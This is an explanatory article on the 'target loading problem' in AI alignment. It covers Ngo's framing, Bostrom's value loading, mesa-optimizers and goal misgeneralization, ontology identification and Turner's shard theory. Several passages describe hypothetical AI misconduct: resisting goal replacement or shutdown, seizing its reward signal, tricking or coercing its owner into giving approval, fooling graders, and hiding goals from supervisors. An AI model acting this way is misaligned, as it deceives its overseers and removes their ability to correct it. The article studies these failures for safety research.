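# The target loading problem: getting an intended goal into an AI at all

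## What the target loading problem is and where the name comes from

The target loading problem is the difficulty of making an artificial intelligence pursue a particular goal, even when its builders know exactly which goal they want it to have. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the problem in a January 2019 blog post, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He had just attended a conference on beneficial AI, where people had quite different reasons for worrying about the technology. The post sorts those reasons into six arguments, and target loading is the second.

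Ngo's claim is about superintelligent agents, AIs far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If we knew precisely what we wanted such an agent to do, we would still not know, "even in theory", how to make one that actually tries to do it. If somebody built one anyway, the goals an observer would infer from its behavior would differ from the goals its makers intended.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had explained what it means not to know how to do something "even in theory" in a 2017 talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. With an arbitrarily large computer, anyone could write a perfect chess program by laying out the whole tree of possible games and working backward from the endings to find the winning moves. The only obstacle is computing power. Soares knew of no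 comparable method for giving an AI a goal. Even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not have built a smarter-than-human AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, or one that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe. (The diamond is the cleaner example, since "without catastrophic side effects" is already hard to state.) Yet he could have written a program for the same computer that strongly optimized the future in a direction he hadn't chosen. On this view, people understood in principle how to make an AI powerful better than they understood how to give it a chosen goal.

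### Training, reward and ascribed goals

Developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it line by line. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets those numbers. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, the network receives a situation and produces an action. A reward function, which is a rule the developers choose, gives the action a score. An algorithm then nudges every parameter in whatever direction makes high-scoring actions more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the network earns with them, each step has roughly the form

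$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. After very many steps, what remains is a set of parameters. The reward function figures in the update rule, but the finished network can go on producing actions whether or not anyone scores them. So developers choose what to score. They have no direct say in what the network ends up aiming for, if it aims for anything.

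To explain what it means for a network to have a goal, Ngo draws on an idea from the philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they glance at an alarm clock and predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. One can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires, and predicting that it will further those desires in the light of those beliefs. People do this with one another, and it also works on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if it would lose a rook later by doing so. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that people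 can predict and explain this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

In these terms, target loading fails when a prediction based on the network's design differs from one based on the goals ascribed to it. The developers expect the network to pursue what they rewarded, but someone who watched it in enough new situations would conclude that it was pursuing a different goal.

As Ngo stressed a year later, the intentional stance helps with prediction only if we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have. Dennett's rule for ascribing desires to people starts from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, but nobody has such a list for a network with a trillion parameters. So the stance makes clear what it means to say that an AI has the wrong goal, but it helps much less in finding out beforehand which goal the AI has.

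Ngo gives two illustrations of how an AI could end up with the wrong goal. The first is evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans have goals very different from spreading their genes. Researchers dispute how far this comparison carries over to machine learning. The second comes from machine learning. Developers can supply only finitely many examples with their rewards, and the network has to extrapolate to everything else. Even if every reward is correct, the examples don't determine what the network will do in a new situation. A person would extrapolate using some sense of what the examples were for, but a network may do it in a way no human would. The evolutionary case is evidence that selection for one thing can produce minds that want other things, and the machine learning case identifies a step at which this could happen to an AI, but neither shows how often it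 will.

Researchers already used the name "inner optimiser problem" for a narrower version of this worry, that training might produce a network that searches for ways to score well on some objective of its own. In the Google talk, Soares had raised the related possibility that a system with a safe overall goal could contain subprocesses that pursue other objectives without limit. Ngo preferred the broader formulation because it keeps the main point and avoids having to define "optimiser", which is difficult. One proposed definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, but Ngo later asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. It is therefore unclear whether humans would meet that definition, which makes it a poor basis for an argument about AI. The target loading problem requires only that we can sensibly ascribe goals to the agent and that those goals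 are the wrong ones.

Ngo thanks Soares for explaining the distinction and for arguing that the problem matters. Soares had drawn a similar distinction three years earlier in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016), which compared AI development to a Moon mission by a civilization that had learned to fly before it learned calculus. That civilization has to build a rocket that does not explode, pick a landing site (which Soares called target selection), and know how to plot a course to any chosen point in the sky (which Soares called alignment). Soares judged alignment the larger part of the work, because learning to steer a rocket in some direction with confidence is harder than going on to steer it to a particular place on the Moon. Ngo does not explain the name "target loading". It appears to combine Soares's "target" with the "value loading problem", the philosopher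 Nick Bostrom's name for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the values people choose for it. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) still treats it as normal to separate aligning an AI to anything at all from deciding what to align it to.

### What the other five arguments would lose

Ngo presented the six arguments as distinct, in the sense that a person could believe any one of them without the rest, and ordered them roughly from the most specific to the most general:

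1. Maximizers are dangerous. A superintelligent AI will act as if it maximizes some utility function (a numerical score over outcomes). Nobody can write one that captures human values, and an AI that optimizes hard for any other will seize control before people can correct it.
2. Target loading. We do not know how to make an agent try to do what we want, even when we know exactly what that is.
3. Prosaic alignment. AI built without any deep new insight into intelligence comes to dominate the economy. Competition punishes whoever slows down to align it, and its decisions grow too complex for people to check.
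4. Human safety. No human is "safe" enough that giving them absolute power would lead to a good long-term future, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values is not safe either.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities. People use obedient AI to invent weapons, manipulate politics or attack infrastructure, or they trust it with huge projects that contain bugs.
6. Large impacts. In the weak version, AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the strong version, it will make humans the second most intelligent species on Earth.

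If someone solved target loading, we could give an agent any goal we can state. We can see what target loading contributes by asking how much of the other five would then be left.

The argument about maximizers still holds, as an example in MIRI's talk shows. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom pursues exactly one scoring function, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The workshop still floods, because the function omits everything else Mickey cares about, and a broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full still has a reason to fetch more water to become more certain. The goal was loaded perfectly, and the problem was the goal Mickey chose. An off switch does not easily fix this. Soares and others had looked for a scoring function that would let operators suspend the system, give it no incentive to influence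 whether they did, and make it take care not to break the switch by accident. As of the talk, they had found none that met all three conditions.

The strength of the maximizer argument depends, though, on what counts as stating a goal. The argument keeps nearly all its force if we have to write a formula, but loses much of it if we can say "follow the intention behind my instructions, then come back and wait" and have the agent adopt that goal as we mean it. Such an agent is close to what Ngo called "aligned" in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview in which he used the word to mean, to a first approximation, "obedient".

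If loading a goal took few resources, prosaic alignment would lose perhaps half its content. A careful company would fall only a little behind a careless one, if at all. But people would still struggle to judge decisions they cannot follow. Ngo adds that many agents serving many humans could come into conflict even if each were fully aligned with somebody.

The human safety argument would still apply if target loading were solved, because it concerns the people who choose the goal. Ngo's extreme case is a human brain that runs for a billion years, by which time its values have probably shifted in ways its original owner would reject. An AI that loaded those values faithfully would have the same shifted values. The misuse argument would also still apply almost entirely, because Ngo defines misuse as catastrophes that could happen even if AI always carried out our intentions as well as it could.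 Reliable loading might even make a stable dictatorship easier. The partial exception is a hacker who tampers with an AI's training data, since that attack works by loading a different target.

The weak version of the claim about large impacts would still hold, because AI could still transform the economy. In the strong version, Ngo expected entities much more intelligent than humans to take charge of the future unless people found a dependable and practical way to stop them. The obvious candidate is a reliable method of giving them goals.

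A failure of target loading can therefore cause disaster without a malicious user, a commercial race or a mistake about what to want. Soares thought this gave the problem a certain priority, because until it is solved, developers with good intentions and developers with bad ones will get equally bad results. That seems right for the superintelligent systems Soares had in mind, but much less obviously so for weaker ones, which people can misuse well before anyone knows how to aim them precisely. Ngo also took other dangers seriously, later splitting concern about existential risk from AI, in the AXRP interview, into roughly 50 percent for alignment, 25 percent for failures of governance related to alignment, and 25 percent for plain misuse or conflicts set off by technological change.

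### The discussion under the post and the later merger

One commenter, JanB, could not see how target loading differed from prosaic alignment, another of the six arguments, since prosaic alignment is a problem only because we cannot make an agent try to do what we want. JanB asked whether it was just one concrete way for a loading failure to end in catastrophe. Ngo replied that prosaic alignment could fail because of target loading, "which I now mostly call 'inner misalignment'", meaning that the trained system does not pursue what its training signal expressed. It could also fail through outer misalignment, where the training signal itself expresses the wrong thing. But Ngo agreed that the two entries were different types of thing, and no longer thought that the post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily.

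Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates whose work had inspired much of the human safety argument, raised a different objection. Ngo had suggested that having so many arguments for one conclusion should make us suspicious, because motivated reasoning may be at work when the conclusion stays fixed while the reasons for it change. Wei Dai answered that many of the supposedly newer reasons were there from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had proposed that an AI should act on an idealized extrapolation of what humanity wants, a proposal that already took human unreliability seriously. Early writers had also feared competition among many AIs, which was one reason they favored a single dominant system.

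Ngo apologized, softened the passage to speak of "(weak) evidence", and listed the changes that seemed real from a newcomer's perspective. The first was greater concern about target loading. The others were less attention to AIs that rewrite themselves, more attention to prosaic alignment, and serious criticism of the claim that advanced AI must be a relentless maximizer. Wei Dai agreed that these changes had happened, but thought they were no larger than one would expect if the field's subject were in fact important. Ngo still slightly lowered his opinion of the original arguments, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". The record supports Wei Dai on target loading in particular. Soares had published the core of the argument in January 2016, and although it had gained attention by 2019, nobody had invented it to replace a reason that failed.

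Ngo later added a note at the top of the post. Ngo now treats the maximizer argument, target loading, prosaic alignment and the strong version of large impacts as parts of a single "second species" argument, and no longer includes human safety as an AI safety problem. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo's report of about 15,000 words, develops the combined argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The argument has four premises. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; that their goals will be misaligned with ours; and that they will gain control of humanity's future. Target loading is now one reason to believe the third premise. The other premises make explicit what the 2019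 version took for granted. They matter because a wrong goal does little harm in a system that barely plans, has goals that extend only a few minutes ahead, or never gets any power.

Ngo's report also distinguishes an agent's "design objectives", which its makers selected it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. For example, evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, though no insect has that aim. An agent has goals of its own to the degree that it understands itself as part of the world, makes plans, judges them by their consequences, considers large-scale effects, acts as a unified whole and adapts as circumstances change. Its goals are formed from the concepts it has learned, and they broaden as those concepts broaden. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a small training world might come to want as many resources as possible in a larger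 one.

The conclusion Ngo draws from this doesn't fit the word "loading" well. For AIs that must handle many new tasks, *AGI safety from first principles* recommends treating the objective function as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations rather than as a specification of the goal we want. Similarly, in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition...”* (2023), Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of kludges with no clean "goal slot" where anyone could put a target. What they finally do will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. It may still be reasonable to describe such a mind as pursuing an objective if it can force the future into some narrow band. But Soares thinks a training scheme that makes an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts would do almost nothing to solve the problem.

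## How it relates to value loading and to inner alignment

Getting from a wish to an AI's behavior takes three steps. People have to decide what they want, express it in a form a machine can use (a formula, a reward function, a set of labeled examples), and make the agent pursue what they expressed. This division comes from *Superintelligence 20* (2015), a thread in an online reading group on Bostrom's work, where a participant listed the steps and asked which ones "value loading" covers. The answer was that it covers only the third, and that the first two are called the "value problem" and the "formalization problem". Someone then objected that nearly all the difficulty must lie in the first two, because once we have really formalized what we want, we are 99 percent of the way to machine code.

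That objection works if a programmer can type the goal directly into the AI, but not for a trained network, because there the formula only scores behavior during training. Target loading, as Ngo first defined it, assumes the goal has already been chosen and covers the other two steps.

### Bostrom's value loading problem

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asks how to give an artificial agent a value that it pursues as a final goal, meaning for its own sake. The first difficulty is timing. An early, unintelligent system may have no way to represent happiness or justice. A superintelligent one could represent them easily, but by then it would already have goals, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from replacing it. Keeping the AI switched off until it understands these concepts may not be possible, because *Superintelligence 20* suggests that it would learn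 them by interacting with the world for a while, which requires it to be running with some goals already.

The most direct method is to write the goal down as a utility function $U$, which gives a number to every possible world $w$, and to build an agent that picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, U(w).$$

Here $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability that $w$ is the actual world if the agent does $a$. Bostrom thinks this might work for someone who wants the digits of pi and does not care what else happens. It looks hopeless for happiness, because the programmer has to define the word, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. People underestimate the task because their own values feel simple to them. Seeing also feels simple, but finding the pepper jar in a kitchen takes an enormous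 amount of computation.

The difficulty Bostrom describes in value loading grows with the complexity of human values, whereas Soares uses the diamond maximizer to illustrate that target loading is difficult even when the goal is very simple.

If programmers can't write human values down, they might search through simulated minds for one that has them, since evolution has already produced those values once. But a search returns whatever passes its formal test, and the programmers don't have a test that captures everything we care about. Running huge numbers of candidate minds could also cause suffering on a vast scale, which Bostrom calls mind crime.

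He argues that reinforcement learning does no better. The agent gets better at estimating which situations lead to reward, but its final goal is always to maximize reward. A sufficiently clever agent would therefore take control of the reward signal, a failure known as wireheading. Other researchers have since disputed the argument's assumption that an agent trained with rewards ends up wanting reward.

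Humans seem to acquire values through a looser process, starting with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire more. Similarly, a newly hatched chick is genetically disposed to want to be near a suitable moving object, and its experience on its first day determines which one. Human genes contain no concept of a person or of well-being, yet adults care deeply about the well-being of particular people. Bostrom calls this process associative value accretion. An AI built this way could acquire values too complex for anyone to code. But the human mechanism took a very long time to evolve and presumably fits only human brains, and a rough copy might lead the AI to value the wrong things. The AI might also come to regard further changes to its goals as corruption and shut the mechanism down, which would be desirable only once it had acquired the right values.

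Motivational scaffolding is a direct answer to the timing dilemma. The programmers give the young AI simple temporary goals, let it develop good concepts, and then swap in the goals they want. But the AI treats the temporary goals as its final goals, so it has a reason to prevent the swap. The programmers could limit its abilities until the swap, or make welcoming the new goals one of the temporary goals. Even then, a human-level AI might have developed an architecture too opaque to edit.

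Bostrom gives the most space to value learning, which he considers potentially the best solution if anyone can make it work. Suppose someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the envelope describes. The AI doesn't know what that is, but it can guess, and it can improve its guesses. If $E$ is its evidence so far and $V(U)$ stands for "$U$ is the utility function the envelope describes", it chooses

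$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid E, a) \sum_U U(w)\, P\big(V(U) \mid w\big).$$

In words, the agent weights each candidate utility function by the probability that it is the right one, and takes the action that does best across all of them. This gives it a strong reason to find out more about which one is right. It also has a reason not to exterminate humanity in the meantime, since the envelope may well mention human welfare. *Superintelligence 21* (2015), a later thread from the reading group, contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Suppose an owner says "friendly" whenever the AI does something good. A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else it values, and tricking the owner would make that evidence less reliable.

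The weak point is the reference to the envelope. If the goal refers to the paper as a physical object, rather than to the paper at a particular time, the AI can write an easier goal on it. So the programmers have to define time, and if they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI can move the hands. The reference also has to keep its meaning if the AI discovers, as in a scientific revolution, that the concepts it started with were confused.

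Two proposed shortcuts are meant to avoid some of this work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining the right utility function as whatever a particular human would write down if they had unlimited computing power. This requires only a mathematical definition of that human, which is much less demanding than a simulation anyone could run. In the other shortcut, the "Hail Mary", the AI does what it estimates superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) defends working on it as a less ideal solution that may be easier to implement.

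A participant in *Superintelligence 21* raised a seemingly more basic problem. The goals "do what is good" and "do what gets labeled good" fit any labels the owner gives the examples equally well, and an agent with the second goal could torture the owner until the labels improve. The reply was that a value learner treats a label as a consequence of goodness, so it gains nothing by forging one. That is true of a value learner, but it assumes that somebody has already built an agent that treats labels that way. The formula describes such an agent, but not how to train a network to become one.

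Bostrom's last two methods mainly suit emulations, which are digital copies of human brains. Operators could adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, though nobody knows whether this would be precise enough to stay safe as the emulation grew far more intelligent. They could also arrange many agents in a hierarchy of supervisors. If each layer has half as many members as the layer it watches, supervision at most doubles the computing needed, because $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. But supervisors can check their tests only on agents less capable than the ones they are about to approve, and very capable agents may hide their goals or coordinate without communicating.

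None of these methods determines which values to load, which Bostrom treats as a separate and more philosophical problem. Someone who could install any goal would still have to choose one, and their moral beliefs probably contain serious errors. Bostrom prefers to leave part of the choice to the AI, for instance by having it extrapolate what humanity wants, as Yudkowsky had proposed. Others use "value loading" more broadly. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) applies it to the whole task of building superintelligences that want outcomes that are good for intelligent life over the long run, including the choice of values.

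### Understanding a value and caring about it

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that Bostrom makes an ordinary problem look exotic. Davis points out that Bostrom uses computer vision to illustrate how hard it is to code happiness, while assuming that AI researchers will solve vision. Davis sees no reason they wouldn't solve ethics too. He considers understanding present-day human ethics one of the easier problems in AI, and one that a dangerous AI would have to solve, since nobody can manipulate people well without knowing what they consider moral. Once an AI has that understanding, he finds it hard to see what stops us from getting the AI to follow it.

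Davis suggests picking a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI cannot tamper with their opinions, and telling the AI not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He offers this only as an ethical minimum that would rule out exterminating or enslaving us.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that an AI could come to understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. It also asks when programmers would install Davis's rule. Before the AI is intelligent, they have to define a dead person's preferences in code themselves, and they may get it wrong. Afterward, they need the AI's help and must already know that its help is honest. Yudkowsky traces the gap between understanding and caring to David Hume's observation that statements about how the world is do not by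 themselves yield statements about how it ought to be. An agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not. Two minds could have the same accurate picture of the world, yet one could prefer a civilization of happy, varied beings to a universe of paperclips while the other prefers the paperclips.

It seems right as a point of logic that understanding doesn't guarantee caring, but this leaves open Davis's practical question of how hard it is to make a system that already understands care as well. Davis's proposal is best read as a version of value learning in which the AI learns its values from the dead. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting an AI that can be "instructed", because the proposal assumes one that takes instructions in the sense people intend.

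Large language models, which learn from human text, have made the question less hypothetical. In an online debate in 2025, one side held that Bostrom had the order of events wrong. He expected programmers to write a crude definition of happiness before the AI existed, and a good representation of happiness to appear only once the AI was too powerful to correct. That side argued that language models form rich representations of such concepts while they are still weak, so developers can use those representations in training.

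The other side answered that Bostrom never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us. He writes that an AI "could know exactly what we meant and yet be indifferent" to it. On this reading, early understanding doesn't count against him unless there is also evidence that training an AI that has it makes the AI care about the right things. Even the critic of Bostrom who started the argument expected bad results from naively rewarding an AI for satisfying a neural network's concept of goodness, and claimed only that the problem had gone from practically impossible to tricky.

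Both sides have a point. Early understanding removes one half of the timing dilemma and much of the difficulty of expressing what we want, because nobody now has to define happiness in terms of memory addresses. But it doesn't make the agent pursue what we expressed, and the debate about target loading is now mostly about that problem.

### Inner alignment and the internal optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined inner and outer alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, five months after Ngo's post. Their definitions depend on a strict idea of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because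 it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, and it may sometimes find a network that runs a search of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use for "below", as the opposite of "meta".

There are then two objectives: the base objective, which training uses to score the network, and the mesa-objective, which the network uses to choose its actions. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

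Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training can spend a total of $P$ units of optimization on a network that will face $N$ different situations, each needing its own solution. Building a network that can do $x$ units of searching for itself costs $f(x)$. Training has to spread what remains over all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it faces. The best choice is

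$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Another unit of internal search is worthwhile as long as the extra optimization it requires, $f'(x)$, is below $N$. So the more varied the tasks, the more training favors networks that search. The model rests on assumptions its authors call questionable, and they did not think the systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers. If developers could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, they wouldn't need to solve inner alignment in this sense.

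Their example of a mismatch is a network that learns to solve mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the network may walk competently to the red objects.

Now suppose that this network contains no search, only habits such as turning toward red patches and walking forward. It has no mesa-objective, so it cannot fail at inner alignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Yet an observer would predict its path best by ascribing to it the goal of reaching red things, and that is enough for Ngo's problem to apply. The drawback of this looser test is that we can ascribe some objective to anything, even a bottle cap, which trivially "optimizes" for behaving like a bottle cap. The habit-driven network is a useful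 case only because the ascribed goal predicts what it will do in new mazes.

Target loading can also fail before training starts. For example, a developer might want the network to reach doors, own only red ones, and connect the reward to a sensor that detects red. A network that pursues this reward is inner-aligned but still heads for the wrong objects. Ngo's 2019 definition covers this case because the developer knew exactly what they wanted. He later said he mostly calls the problem "inner misalignment", a term that excludes this case.

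| Term | Deciding what is wanted | Expressing it | Making the agent pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target loading, as first defined | Already done | Included | Included, with or without an internal optimizer |
| Value loading, 2014 sense | Separate problem | Included | Included |
| Value loading, broad 2015 sense | Included | Included | Included |
| Outer alignment | Already done | Included | Not included |
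| Inner alignment, 2019 sense | Not included | Not included | Included, if the agent is a mesa-optimizer |

### One failure, described three ways

By 2022 people were applying the term "inner misalignment" to much more than mesa-optimizers, and Ngo tried to define it in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). He offers what he calls three and a half framings, and the maze example shows how they differ.

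One is based on how a trained network behaves. The network is trained until it earns high reward, then tested somewhere new without further training. If it acts incompetently, its capabilities have failed to carry over. If it competently does something undesirable, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score that behavior highly, and inner if it would score it low. Ngo also calls the inner kind goal misgeneralization. The network that walks to red objects would score 0 in the new setting, so its failure is inner. But this classification requires us to apply the original reward function to the new setting, and it can be unclear how to do that. For example, if the new mazes have curtained archways instead of doors, the reward function may not specify whether an archway counts as a door. This ambiguity grows as the test gets further from training, and Ngo worries most about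 AIs that stay competent very far from their training.

A second framing classifies a failure by its cause, so it doesn't require scoring the new maze. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards caused it, and inner if it came from inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a network extrapolates from its examples. Every reward in the red-door mazes was correct, so the failure is again inner. Ngo concedes that both factors contribute to everything a network does, and suggests measuring how much the rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The label "inner" also doesn't indicate how hard a failure is to prevent. A handful of training mazes with blue doors might have prevented this one.

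In the framing Ngo mainly uses, a goal is a network's internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how valuable the network estimates those outcomes to be. It is a final goal if the correlation holds after controlling for other features. In the maze, researchers would look for representations of "reached a door" and "reached something red", then use cases where the two differ to see which one the value estimates follow. If they follow red, the network has a misaligned goal. A network that doesn't estimate values, even implicitly, has no goals and is neither aligned nor misaligned, so the bundle of habits that failed the behavioral test isn't misaligned under this framing. As of 2022, Ngo could point to neurons in a game-playing network that tracked whether an opponent had taken its flag, but nobody knew exactly how such representations affected behavior,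 or whether the language model GPT-3 estimated the value of outcomes in a conversation.

Ngo adds that when an AI keeps learning after release, the cause of its bad behavior depends on how readily its goals change. If a few penalties would quickly stop the maze network from pursuing red, then whoever chooses the rewards is largely to blame for continued bad behavior. If its goals barely respond to penalties, the cause lies in earlier training, and better feedback may come too late to prevent a catastrophe that takes only a few steps.

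### Turner's objection to the division

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that dividing the problem into inner and outer alignment makes it look harder than it is. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he criticizes the plan that the two terms suggest, which is to find an objective that captures what we want very closely, train an AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that objective.

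Suppose we want diamonds, and we train an AI to make plans that a grader rates highly for diamond production. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the AI cares about high ratings rather than diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the grader, so the grader must withstand attack by a superintelligence. Turner is 95 percent confident that any such grader can be fooled, because there are vastly many possible plans and real-world judgments are not crisp. People have failed to write safe objectives even for diamonds and strawberries. Others take this to show that alignment is hard, but Turner counts it partly as evidence that the approach is wrong.

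Turner proposes thinking of reward as a chisel that shapes the network, so the reward doesn't have to match the goal it is meant to instill. Humans, the only generally intelligent minds known to have human values, did not get them by adopting a perfect grading rule. Turner also thinks trained agents probably won't care primarily about their own reward, which would make Bostrom's reason for rejecting reinforcement learning much weaker.

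Turner isn't alone in doubting the division between outer and inner alignment. He quotes Christiano, who does not think one can look at a system and say which part is which, and who uses the terms mostly for a particular two-step strategy. Turner also quotes Ngo's advice to treat the objective function as a tool for shaping motivations. Turner grants that the terms have some uses, and he objects to some versions of them more than others.

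Turner makes a strong case against requiring a perfect objective. Developers who want an AI to make diamonds may never need a formula that is safe to maximize. For them, expressing the goal and making the agent pursue it become a single training problem, which is still unsolved. Turner writes that developers could control what a network learns through the rewards they give "if we knew what we were doing", which would mean knowing in advance which rewards produce which goals.

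## Why a known goal may fail to become the agent's goal

Developers who know which goal they want could write it into an AI's program or train the AI with rewards that express it. Nobody builds capable AIs by writing in a goal, but trying to define one on paper shows how many assumptions a definition relies on, even when the goal is simple and computing power is unlimited.

### Writing the goal into a program

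Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would make as much diamond as possible on a finite but impossibly large computer. He defines diamond physically. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond for as long as it has covalent bonds (bonds made of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. If $\tau_i(h)$ is the total time that carbon atom $i$ spends in this state during a history $h$ of the universe, the program should maximize

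$$U(h) = \sum_i \tau_i(h).$$

The goal is simple enough that nobody has to translate human values into code, and the agent has few ways to satisfy the definition with something we wouldn't call diamond. With unlimited computing power, the agent can compare every hypothesis and every plan. Yudkowsky also describes an easier version, in which the computer sits outside the world it acts on and the agent never meets others like itself. The main difficulty left in that version seems to be ontology identification, which means finding the things a goal is about inside the agent's own model of the world.

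The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* explains the difficulty using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its sensations and rewards. Suppose programmers want AIXI to maximize diamonds instead of reward. They know that each program's output predicts the bits that will arrive from AIXI's webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the Earth, but in an unknown format, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in it. The best program might even work by simulating a universe whose inhabitants do the predicting. Asking for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since AIXI could take over the webcam and show itself pictures.

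The programmers could fix the format in advance. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. Every carbon atom in these universes has the label 6 and a list of its bonds. A short function can count the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s in any future the agent imagines.

But our universe isn't made of indivisible atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a universe of indivisible atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do in our universe as a result.

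A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and has no candidate formula for it, even for an agent with infinite computing power. Teaching the agent today's physics only postpones the problem, because something else may underlie quantum fields. A realistic agent would probably run into the problem sooner. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. The function that counted diamonds in the old representation might not work on the new one.

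Rebinding can also require a new decision about what we want. A goal stated in terms of indivisible atoms doesn't specify whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition does, but only because he already knew about neutrons. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which is another rebinding problem.

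One suggestion is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that people can read, then search its model for whatever fits the description of a diamond or causes pictures of diamonds. A commenter on the article thought the whole difficulty came from the toy example, which tempts people to write a definition straight into a model of the world. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same method again after its theory of physics changed. This seems a good answer for systems that learn their own concepts, as neural networks do. But the commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is still a real problem. A network could keep an excellent concept of diamond however many times its theory of physics changed, without having diamonds as a goal.

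These imaginary programs at least have an obvious slot for the goal, the function that counts diamonds. Soares expects early AIs to be a tangle with no such slot. In the 2023 MIRI post, he explains that the diamond problem was meant to direct attention to building a mind around something like a slot, which would have to stay stable while the mind reflects on itself. He thinks people misread him as worrying only about what fills the slot. In his view, building such a mind takes a mastery of cognition that we are very unlikely to reach unless we favor designs that people can understand and aim. He expects a full superintelligence to have organized itself around a particular goal, but he thinks that by then it will not let anyone change that goal. The post states these views without arguing for them, so it mainly clarifies what a solution would have to achieve.

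### Turner's proposal and Soares's reply

Turner thinks that fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes one way this could happen, though he admits that many of the details are made up. It relies on shard theory, in which an agent's values consist of "shards", or influences on its decisions that become active in particular situations.

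Developers first train a large network to predict data that contains more about diamonds than usual, so that it forms a concept of diamond while learning about the world. Next they train it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Then they reward it for approaching diamonds. Since the network already represents whether a diamond is nearby, a small change to its parameters is enough to produce something like "if there is a diamond, go to it".

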